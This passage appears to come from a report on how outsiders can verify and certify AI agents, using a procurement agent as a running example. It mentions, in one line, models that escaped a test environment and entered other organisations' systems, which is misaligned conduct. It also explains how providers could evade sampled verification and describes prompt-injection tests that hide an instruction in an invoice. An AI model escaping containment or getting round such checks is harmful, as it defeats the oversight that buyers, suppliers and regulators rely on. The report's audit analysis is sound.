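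The same calculation applies to whole requests. Suppose the procurement agent handles 1,000 invoices a week, one request each, and the developer secretly sends 50 of them to a cheaper model. Every block of those 50 requests is wrong. An auditor who picks 60 requests at random and checks one block from each has about a 96% chance of finding at least one substitution. In Jin and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B, a check took 12.5 seconds with four-layer blocks, so 60 checks would take 12.5 minutes.

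Rare cheating is much harder to catch. If the developer uses another model for one invoice, to favour a partner, the auditor has a 6% chance of picking that request. If it tampers with only one of the model's eight blocks for that invoice, the chance of detection falls to 0.75%. A developer that replaced the whole model for one invoice every week would face about a 96% chance of discovery within a year, which might deter it. But if the committed model itself favours partners, every check will pass, because AFTUNE detects only departures from that model.

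Detection rates for fine-tuning vary just as widely. If a provider skipped a quarter of the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks would catch it 87.3% of the time. If it changed 10% of the parameters at a single step, checking half the blocks would catch it only 50% of the time, although smaller blocks would raise this to 74.9%.

Recording the evidence slowed full fine-tuning of two language models by 11–36% and their answers by 4–15%. It required 0.8 to 3.8 megabytes of storage per answer, and 131 to 304 gigabytes for fine-tuning on 2,048 training examples.

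AFTUNE also has to tolerate the small differences that can arise when the same calculation runs on different chips. At 16-bit precision, these differences are large enough for a provider to hide a deliberate change among them. Jin and colleagues doubt that a provider could work out such a change quickly enough to answer a live request, but they recommend at least 32-bit precision anyway. This would add to the cost of running a model that normally uses 16 bits or fewer.

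AFTUNE was designed for enclaves with little memory (16 gigabytes in the tests). Protected GPUs can now hold much larger models, which weakens the reason for checking one block at a time. The method remains useful when the main computation runs on unprotected chips or across many servers.

Other designs check samples without an enclave. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a complete run took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a small part of it took 12 milliseconds. But the evidence includes some of the model's weights, so repeated audits would gradually expose them.

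Song combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs and allows for normal rounding errors, so the provider can keep running its usual model. Under the default settings, the provider passes if less than half of the computation is wrong. At exactly half, each sample has a 1/2 chance of missing the fault, so 105 samples all miss it with probability 2^−105. Even if the provider tried 2^64 times to get samples that miss the fault, its chance of success would be at most 2^−41. Song needs 105 samples for each of three kinds of check, or 315 in total. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth would raise the total to 2,073 samples and require about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song's main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

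### Computing on secrets from both sides

With multi-party computation, the developer can hide its model from the auditor while the auditor hides its tests from the developer. They split each secret number into random shares, one for each party. In arithmetic that wraps around at 101, for example, an invoice amount of 40 could become 73 and 68, because 73 + 68 = 141 and 141 − 101 = 40. Neither share reveals the amount by itself. To add two secret numbers, each party adds its own shares, but to multiply them, the parties must exchange disguised messages. At the end, they combine their shares of the result and learn only the result.

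A language model performs billions of multiplications per token. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) identifies communication between the parties as a large part of the overhead. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite Priveri, which took 22.1 seconds to produce one token with Llama-2-7B. At that rate, writing 500 tokens for each of 1,000 test invoices would take about 128 days. The method is more practical for small calculations, such as comparing a few totals from the manufacturer's records with totals from its bank.

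Many designs also assume that the parties will not collude, and some of the faster ones assume that everyone follows the protocol, which an auditor cannot safely assume of a developer it suspects of cheating. The developer could also supply a different model from the one it sells, so it would still need to publish a commitment to its model beforehand. Because the parties have to be online together, the process does not automatically leave evidence that a regulator could check later.

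### What the developer could prove about the procurement agent

The spending limit is the easiest of the three claims to prove, and the proof doesn't have to involve the model. The manufacturer could commit to each week's payment records and prove that no payment exceeded the limit. It could also prove that no supplier received more than a set total in one day, which would catch payments that the agent had split to stay under the limit. These proofs need only simple arithmetic, and an insurer could verify them without seeing any supplier's name or price. The manufacturer might leave a payment out of the records, but its bank could confirm the number and total value of the transfers.

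Leaks are harder to define. The manufacturer could prove that no message to one supplier contained another's account number or an exact price from another's invoices, but a message implying that a competitor charges about 10% less would still pass this check. The manufacturer could instead prove that a particular language model checked every message and flagged none, but this would be evidence about leaks only to the extent that the model detects them.

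Favouritism is the hardest to define formally, because people disagree about what counts as fair. The developer could prove that swapping the names of a partner and another supplier on 1,000 pairs of invoices never changed the agent's decision, but an agent could pass this test and still favour partners it recognises by their addresses or invoice layouts. Comparing approval rates might reveal such a preference, but partners could have a higher rate simply because they make fewer mistakes. Someone has to choose a definition of fairness before the developer can prove anything, and a developer left to choose would have reason to pick one that its agent meets.

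### How the methods compare

The costs below come from different tasks and models, so they indicate scale and do not rank the methods precisely.

| Method | What stays hidden, and from whom | Whom people must trust | Cost | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and reading rooms | The developer's secrets from the public, but not from the auditor; the developer may see the tests | The auditor to keep secrets; the developer to show everything relevant | Roughly $300,000 to over $1 million for the two lower levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose | The widest range, including how staff made decisions and whether they overruled warnings |
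| Enclaves (TEEs) | The model from the auditor; the tests from the developer | The chip's maker and whoever controls the machine | 1–3% slower answers on well-configured new GPUs; 33–38% in a trial that inspected the model's internals | Any test or file check that both sides approve |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The model or records from everyone else; the developer sees the tests | The cryptography and the software that implements it | 71–93 times the normal reading time for FlashProve | Exact statements about a committed model or set of records |
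| Commit-and-sample checks, as in AFTUNE | The model from the customer; the provider sees the requests | The chip's maker, and the customer to keep its choice of samples secret | 4–15% slower answers, plus 6–27 seconds per check on language models | Whether the provider often departed from the committed model |
| Multi-party computation | The model from the auditor; the tests from the developer | The parties not to collude and, in some designs, to follow the protocol | About 22 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model | Small joint calculations on data that neither side will hand over |

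## The case for certifying agents before deployment

A manufacturer choosing among five procurement agents is unlikely to arrange an enclave test or check a cryptographic proof for each one. Before it connects an agent to its payment system, it wants to know that someone competent has examined that agent. If a certifier examines the agent or its developer once, every buyer can use the result.

Buyers have few alternatives to certification, because AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software, as Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* notes. Even if they did, 200 customers who each spent $20,000 on an inspection would spend $4 million in total, mostly repeating one another's work.

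Some harm is also hard to reverse. A bank may be able to recall a mistaken payment, but if an agent leaks a supplier's price list to a competitor, the leak can't be undone. An inquiry afterwards would help only suppliers whose prices had not yet leaked. Every copy of the agent would have the same fault, so many customers could suffer the same loss in the same week.

Insurers have particular reason to fear simultaneous losses. They also need a common standard for judging agents, because without one they have little basis for charging a careful developer less than a careless one. The founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies agents and sells insurance for them, made this argument to Fortune (2025). They pointed to insurers' role in creating safety tests for electrical appliances and crash tests for cars. The comparison slightly overstates the role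 of outside certification, since American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards and independent crash tests are done in addition.

CFO Dive links the interest in assurance to the incidents of July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and entered other organisations' systems. These incidents explain why buyers are nervous, but they are weaker support for certification before deployment, because they happened during testing and a certificate for a finished product would probably not have prevented them.

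### What a certificate can cover

A developer that advertises its procurement agent as "certified" may mean that a certifier examined the company, the agent, or only the paperwork the law requires for that type of product. A running copy of the agent can also carry a certificate as a signed file that other companies' software can check.

| What is certified | Criteria | Evidence | Certifier | Valid for | Grounds for withdrawal |
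|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's management system (ISO/IEC 42001) | Policies, risk and impact assessments, internal audits | Documents, records and interviews | An accredited certification body | Three years, with annual checks | Serious or persistent failures; refusing a check |
| A particular agent (AIUC-1) | More than 50 controls in six areas | Adversarial tests, code, settings, logs and policies | AIUC, using reports from auditors it accredits | 12 months, with tests at least every three months | Failure to keep up the tests |
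| A regulated product (EU AI Act) | Legal requirements on data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security | Technical documentation; in some cases data and further tests | The provider, or an outside "notified body" | Up to four or five years from a notified body; no fixed term for self-assessment | The system no longer complies and the provider does not fix it |
| A running agent (signed credential) | Whatever standard the signer names | An earlier audit, plus a cryptographic check at each use | Whoever signs it | Minutes to months | A stolen key, an unapproved change or a failed retest |

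### Certifying the developer's management system

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for how an organisation manages AI. A developer that follows it has to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the developer may leave out any that do not apply if it justifies the omission.

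The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The certifier first reviews the documents and the design of the management system, then examines how the system works in practice. For the procurement agent, the certifier might read the developer's risk assessment for supplier data in the first stage. In the second, it might pick a recent release and ask for proof that someone did the checks the company's procedure requires.

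A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certifiers. Published in 2025, it adds requirements for AI to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, including what auditors must know and how much time an audit needs. The general rules bar a certifier from consulting for the applicant. They also require it to suspend a certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the standard or refuses an annual check. If the company doesn't fix the problem, the certifier must withdraw the certificate or narrow its scope.

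This is the most established voluntary scheme, but it gives a buyer little information about any one product. The developer defines which parts of its business the certificate covers and decides how much risk to accept. A developer could rate favouritism towards its partners as a minor risk, record its reasons, review the decision every year and keep its certificate, even if nobody had sent the agent a test invoice.

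### How AIUC-1 certifies an agent

AIUC launched the AIUC-1 certification in 2025 to examine the agent itself. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Many correspond to known attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, in which hidden text gives the agent instructions. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), AIUC reviews the standard every quarter and added controls for voice agents in January 2026.

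A company first decides which agents to include in the assessment. Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, says companies with several agents usually start with those that have the most autonomy, handle the most sensitive data or could do the most damage. AIUC's staff then compare the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and help it close the gaps. The whole assessment typically takes four to eight weeks.

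An accredited auditor collects the evidence about controls and writes the report. Sensiba, another audit firm, says the evidence includes the code, configuration and logs of the version in use, which is more than ISO/IEC 42001 requires an auditor to see. AIUC runs the technical tests, which consist of thousands of hostile prompts. Fieldguide (2026), a certified company whose agents help accountants with audits, says the test scenarios come from real incidents. A certificate lasts 12 months and requires new tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

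A tester might hide an instruction in an invoice telling the procurement agent to send back another supplier's prices. Suppose the agent resists 3,000 independent attacks like this. If it leaked in more than 0.1% of such attacks, it would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, so a buyer could reasonably conclude that the leak rate is lower. But even at a rate of 0.1%, an agent that received 1,000 similar attacks in a year would have a 63% chance of at least one leak. These figures apply only to attacks like those in the test.

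The spending limit also fits AIUC-1 well, because the standard covers unauthorised actions. Favouritism towards the developer's business partners doesn't fit any of the six areas as clearly, so a buyer who cared about it would have to ask what AIUC had tested.

Agents can meet some requirements without being tested. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy safety and society controls, and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse. A certificate may therefore rest on testing with thousands of attacks for one risk and a written policy for another.

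The vendor also largely controls the audit's scope. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. In November 2026 the accounting software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A platform may run several agents. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

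### Who owns AIUC-1, and what the AICPA adds

The security research organisation MITRE, the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and others helped AIUC with the standard. KPMG, which has certified one of its AI products, says that more than 250 corporate security leaders belong to the AIUC-1 consortium. But AIUC wrote and owns the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a catalogue of software standards, cautions that the scheme is the commercial initiative of a single small company.

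ISO/IEC 42001 separates these roles more than AIUC-1 does. ISO publishes the standard, accreditation bodies approve the certifiers, and the certifiers may not act as consultants. With AIUC-1, the staff who help a company prepare belong to the organisation that later tests it. Schellman's chief executive, Desai, criticised the White House accord for leaving room for assessors to judge controls they had helped design, and the AIUC-1 process leaves similar room. However, outside firms gather much of the evidence, so the scheme is not simply one company checking its own work. One of these firms, the British standards and certification company BSI, assesses operational controls for AIUC-1 and also certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001.

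In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint certification with AIUC, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). SOC 2 is the AICPA's framework for reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Many business customers already ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report. The joint certification is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine.

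Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense for the procurement agent because SOC 2 could cover who at the developer can read supplier data and who can approve a release, while AIUC-1 would cover how the agent responds to a malicious invoice. The combination also brings in accountants, whose profession has its own rules on independence, but it won't necessarily make the examinations more demanding. Zeltser notes that SOC reports have had their own credibility problems, as audit firms compete for clients by promising a "fast and easy" result.

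The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that sets security standards for cloud computing, helps buyers find such certificates in a public register called STAR. At Level 1, a company publishes its own answers to a questionnaire about its controls, while Level 2 requires an outside assessment. Since June 2026, listed companies that hold AIUC-1 have been able to display its trustmark beside their entry (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The trustmark can therefore appear next to Level 1 answers that nobody outside the company has checked. The listing is also not an independent check of AIUC-1, because the Alliance contributed to that standard.

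### Self-assessment and outside bodies under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require "high-risk" AI systems to pass a conformity assessment before anyone may sell or use them. To pass, a provider must meet the Act's requirements to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, give deployers adequate instructions, allow human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and security. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system.

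Providers can do their own assessments of most systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, including those that screen job applicants, mark exams, assess people's creditworthiness or help judges apply the law. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act and does not need an outside body's approval.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces or infer their emotions, are the exception on that list. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. High-risk AI inside products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices and lifts, follows the procedure for that product.

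Lawmakers relied on self-assessment for a reason similar to the argument about scarce auditors. In the Act's preamble, they accept limits on outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers have more experience with product safety than with the other risks of AI. As a result, a hiring agent faces a weaker outside check than its CE mark suggests. The mark usually records the provider's own conclusion, although public authorities can inspect the system later and order it off the market.

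A notified body has much better access than most auditors. It can examine the training and test data, request more evidence and run tests. It can also ask for the trained model, including its parameters, if all other reasonable means have failed to settle whether the system complies. The Act requires it to keep trade secrets confidential, much as an audit contract would. The certificate lasts up to four years for systems on the list of sensitive uses and up to five for AI in regulated products. A provider can apply for an extension after a new assessment, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment immediately.

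None of this applies yet. The duties for the sensitive uses were due to start in August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even then, the duties will probably not cover the procurement agent, because paying companies' invoices is not on the list. If the same developer adapted it to rank job applicants, the new version would normally be high-risk, and the developer could assess it without outside help.

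### A credential that another company can check

A certificate on the developer's website does little for a supplier whose computer has just received a message from an agent. Suppose the manufacturer's agent offers to pay a $9,000 invoice early in return for a discount. The supplier would like to know that this is the approved agent and that it has the authority to make the offer. A signed credential, which is a small file that comes with the message, could answer both questions. It might look like this:

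| Field | Entry for the procurement agent |
|---|---|
| Version | A hash of the approved model, instructions and harness |
| Operator | The manufacturer |
| Tools | Read invoices, search the order database, release payments |
| Limits | $10,000 per payment; $50,000 per supplier per day |
| Basis | The certificate it relies on and the date of the last test |
| Public key | The key that matches a private key held by the agent's host |
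| Expiry and status | An end date and the address of a revocation list |

The certifier and the manufacturer should sign different parts of an agent's certificate. The certifier can vouch for the version it tested, but only the manufacturer can say how much of its own money the agent may spend.

The supplier's software first sends a random number, which the agent's host signs with its private key. This shows that the host holds the key and has not just copied someone else's credential. The software then verifies both signatures, using public keys it already trusts, and checks that the credential has not expired or been revoked and that the offer is within the limits. The whole exchange can take well under a second and doesn't require a phone call to the manufacturer.

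The manufacturer could still install another version of the software and keep the key, unless an enclave holds the key and uses it only while the approved version is running. The payment system also has to enforce the limits, because the credential only records them.

A credential can also reveal too much. A supplier who learns that the agent may pay up to $10,000 without review has a reason to send invoices for $9,990. The agent could show only the fields that matter for the transaction, or use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a $9,000 payment is below the limit without revealing the limit.

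A certifier can revoke credentials by publishing a list with one bit per credential, where 1 means revoked. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, has published a format whose lists have at least 131,072 bits, or 16 kilobytes. The supplier downloads the whole list, so the certifier cannot tell which agent the supplier is dealing with. This provides much of the same benefit as private information retrieval, a method of fetching one database entry without revealing which one, but takes far less computation.

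Partners that download the revocation list less often save effort but learn of revocations later. If the procurement agent pays 1,000 invoices a week, around the clock, it could make about 143 payments between revocation and the next update when its partners refresh the list daily, or about six when they refresh it hourly. Alternatively, the certifier could issue credentials that expire after an hour and refuse to renew an agent's credential when something goes wrong, but a breakdown in the certifier's own systems would then stop every honest agent too.

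### Do voluntary seals attract the wrong applicants?

A developer with a doubtful product may want a certificate more than a developer with a good reputation does. If the certifier is lenient, certified products could end up worse than uncertified ones. Economists call this adverse selection, and there is good evidence that it happened with an earlier technology.

In the early 2000s, websites could pay TRUSTe, a certification organisation, up to $7,999 a year to display a seal about their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular. It measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites with an automated system. The system entered a different email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed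 sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

| | Sites in the sample | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type. It was smaller but still present among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

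TRUSTe's membership seems to have deteriorated over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 counted as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so this trend is less certain than the main comparison. Still, it is plausible that reputable early members gave the seal a good name and that users took years to notice that later members were different.

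BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants more closely, and Edelman credits this for its better record. The evidence for this is weak. With only three untrustworthy sites, the difference could easily be chance, and the estimate was reversed among sites with forms or downloads. Closer examination also had drawbacks. BBBOnLine built up a backlog, had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

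TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed, that every successful applicant had to make changes first, and that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. It also said that one of four sites Edelman had singled out was on its membership list only because of a database error. Removing one site from the count would lower the share from 5.4% to 5.3%. The complaint about SiteAdvisor is more serious, because a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But users who saw a seal of trust probably expected protection from spyware whether or not the rules covered it.

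Later events supported Edelman's doubts about TRUSTe's diligence. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013, and the company agreed to pay $200,000 to settle.

### Whether agent certificates would do better

Edelman shows that a seal is useful only if trustworthy parties are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. A party's chance of holding the seal is its chance of applying multiplied by its chance of passing, so a strict test can compensate when untrustworthy parties are more likely to apply.

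Suppose that 10% of procurement agents leak supplier data. Their developers are keen to reassure buyers, so 60% of them apply for a certificate, compared with 20% of the others. Of the sound agents that apply, 95% pass. The value of the certificate then depends on how many leaky agents get through:

| | 30% of leaky applicants pass | 5% of leaky applicants pass |
|---|---|---|
| Certified agents that leak | 9.5% | 1.7% |
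| Uncertified agents that leak | 10.1% | 11.7% |

A buyer gains almost nothing by choosing an agent certified with the weaker test, but a certificate based on the stronger test is very informative, even though the wrong developers were three times as likely to apply.

Supporters of AIUC-1 can fairly say that it comes closer to the stronger test than TRUSTe did. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, whereas AIUC attacks the agent and repeats the tests every quarter. In Zeno.FM's podcast *AIUC-1*, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a representative of Schellman argue that competition cannot weaken the result, because an agent either passes thousands of hostile tests or does not. This argument is good for prompt injection but poor for requirements that an applicant can meet with a document, and AIUC still decides how hard the tests are.

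They also reply that if AIUC has to insure against damage caused by the agents it certifies, it has a financial reason to be strict. TRUSTe had no comparable incentive, and its terms forbade users from relying on its certificates. But Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports that AIUC earns commissions on policies from a partner insurer. If so, the partner would bear most of the immediate loss, and AIUC would lose money mainly if the partner cut the commission or ended the arrangement.

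Insurance also encourages certifiers to be strict only about losses that lead to claims. A mistaken $500,000 payment would quickly lead to a claim. But a supplier that loses orders because the agent prefers the developer's partners may never find out, so neither AIUC nor its insurer has much financial reason to look for that fault.

Well-known early customers are weak evidence either way, since TRUSTe's first members were reputable too. AIUC could offer better evidence by publishing how many applicants fail and how many certified agents later fail a retest. An insurer that covered both certified and uncertified agents could go further and repeat Edelman's comparison, measuring insurance claims instead of junk mail and spyware.

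## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor that depends on developers for its fees has a reason to be lenient, and the buyer of a procurement agent can't easily tell whether it was. Defenders of developer-paid audits answer that auditors need to protect their credibility, because a firm that passed an agent that leaked data would lose clients once the leak became public and could be disciplined by its professional body. Critics reply that the clients are developers, many of whom would prefer a lenient auditor to a respected one. They argue that professional rules cannot keep auditors honest while a dissatisfied developer can hire another, so an outside body should choose and pay them.

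The two sides disagree about whether an auditor would report differently if someone else had chosen and paid it, and researchers can test this.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to commission an outside audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, though the rules otherwise look strict on paper. Auditors need technical qualifications and a certificate that they must renew every two years. An audit firm must give up a plant after three years, and it can lose its certificate for a false report.

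Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a change to that arrangement in an experiment with the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the existing ones.

| | Usual system | New rules |
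|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The plant chooses its auditor | The researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant pays, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | A central pool pays a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Re-checking | Very little | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee varies from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees according to how well the auditor's readings match the re-checks |

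A proper audit of a typical plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors charging the usual price were in many cases probably skipping measurements. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges re-check plants in both groups. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors were apparently writing down numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

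Across all pollutants, the usual auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the re-checkers did. The new rules removed about 80% of this excess. The estimates imply that for every 100 readings over the limit, auditors reported roughly 35 as too high under the usual system and 86 under the new one.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new system, so the change cannot be due to the new system using better auditors. Each firm had the same name, certificate and professional obligations under both. This is strong evidence against relying on reputation and rules alone, at least in that market.

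Plants under the new rules also responded by polluting less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report.

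The experiment changed appointment, payment and re-checking together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group when the reward for accuracy began. This suggests that the reward mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who expects re-checks may still understate pollution if leniency wins the next contract, and could keep a higher fee from the plant as profit. The full package did not eliminate false reports. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of re-checks.

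### How far this carries over to AI

Like a factory owner in Gujarat, a developer that hires an auditor for its procurement agent can shop around and decline to renew the contract. However, an auditor of AI has less need to lie. Chimney emissions have a legal limit, so an auditor who wants to please the owner has to falsify any reading above it. Nobody has set a legal limit for favouritism among suppliers, so an auditor could please the developer by testing only for crude favouritism, or by leaving the question out of the audit, without writing anything false. Re-checks would catch very little of this.

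The Gujarat result therefore applies best to claims based on a clear measurement. For example, if an auditor reports that an agent never exceeded its spending limit in 1,000 trials, a second team can repeat the trials.

Reputation may also matter more in AI than it did in Gujarat, which had dozens of obscure audit firms. Only a few organisations can evaluate an advanced model, and journalists and researchers read what they publish. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in a concentrated market, and even in Gujarat they found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more. But they add that recent American history suggests concentration is not enough without oversight. A few agencies dominate credit ratings, yet biased ratings still appear to have been a serious problem.

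Two other differences make reform harder in AI. Gujarat's plants cut pollution because a regulator punished bad results, while a developer that breaks a voluntary commitment such as the White House accord faces no legal penalty. AI auditors can also depend on developers for access as well as money. METR took no fee for its inquiry at OpenAI but still relied on the company for access, which a central pool of fees would not have changed.

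### Facebook's privacy assessments

Technology companies have already chosen and paid their own assessors. In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the accounting firm PwC to carry out the assessments, although the FTC had to approve the choice.

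PwC concluded in its report for the two years to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance. In December 2015, during that period, Facebook learned that the developer of a personality quiz had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The data covered up to 87 million people. The public learned the scale of the transfer from journalists in 2018.

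The Facebook case shows that a qualified, government-approved assessor can give a clean report on a programme with a serious failure. It is weaker evidence that payment caused the clean report. PwC judged controls that Facebook had designed, and an assessor in that position can miss a failure simply by relying on what managers tell it.

The FTC's 2019 remedy dealt more with how Facebook's assessor gathered evidence than with who paid the assessor. Along with a $5 billion penalty, a new order required the assessor to gather its own facts and do its own sampling and testing, without relying primarily on management's assertions. The FTC also gained the power to remove an assessor, but Facebook still paid for the assessments.

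### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City went further by requiring auditors to be independent by law. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants to have the tools audited every year for racial and gender bias. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the company or the result. The employer must post the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses such a tool. But the employer hires the auditor and also judges whether the law covers its tool.

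In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. These low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law, because an employer with no posted report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have an audit that it prefers not to post. Two employers with identical software can also have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives to the software's score. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

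Audits under the law compare the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups, and American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began looking.

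An employer has good reason to withhold a bad result. The law sets no minimum score, but a low ratio on a public website could help an applicant who sues for discrimination, and the fine for posting nothing is only $500 to $1,500 a day. The public record may therefore have been biased even if the auditors were honest, because employers could choose which reports to publish. Changing who pays the auditor would not fix this unless the auditor also had to send its report to someone other than the client.

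Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Wright and colleagues had been unable to classify such cases.

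The city promised improvements (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). By November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) was telling companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. That might uncover more audits, but the department would first have to find out which employers use these tools.

### Grading independence from 0 to 3

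Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that New York's definition of an independent auditor deals only with who controls the auditor. Their protocol of September 2026 adds two other ways for an audit to lack independence. An auditor may use an AI model that has the same weaknesses as the agent it is checking, or it may rely on records that the agent or its developer could have altered. The protocol grades each audit from 0 to 3 on all three:

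| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different model version, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider, who can rewrite the logs |
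| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most the same cloud; the model family, vendor and tools all differ | Only a provider that invents records before an outside witness logs them |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No component that learned from data, and a separate route to the records | Only someone who defeats the protected hardware or cryptographic proof behind the records |

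The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weak point. For example, even if a regulator appointed the auditor (grade 3), the audit would get a 0 if the auditor ran the agent's own model on the agent's own account of events.

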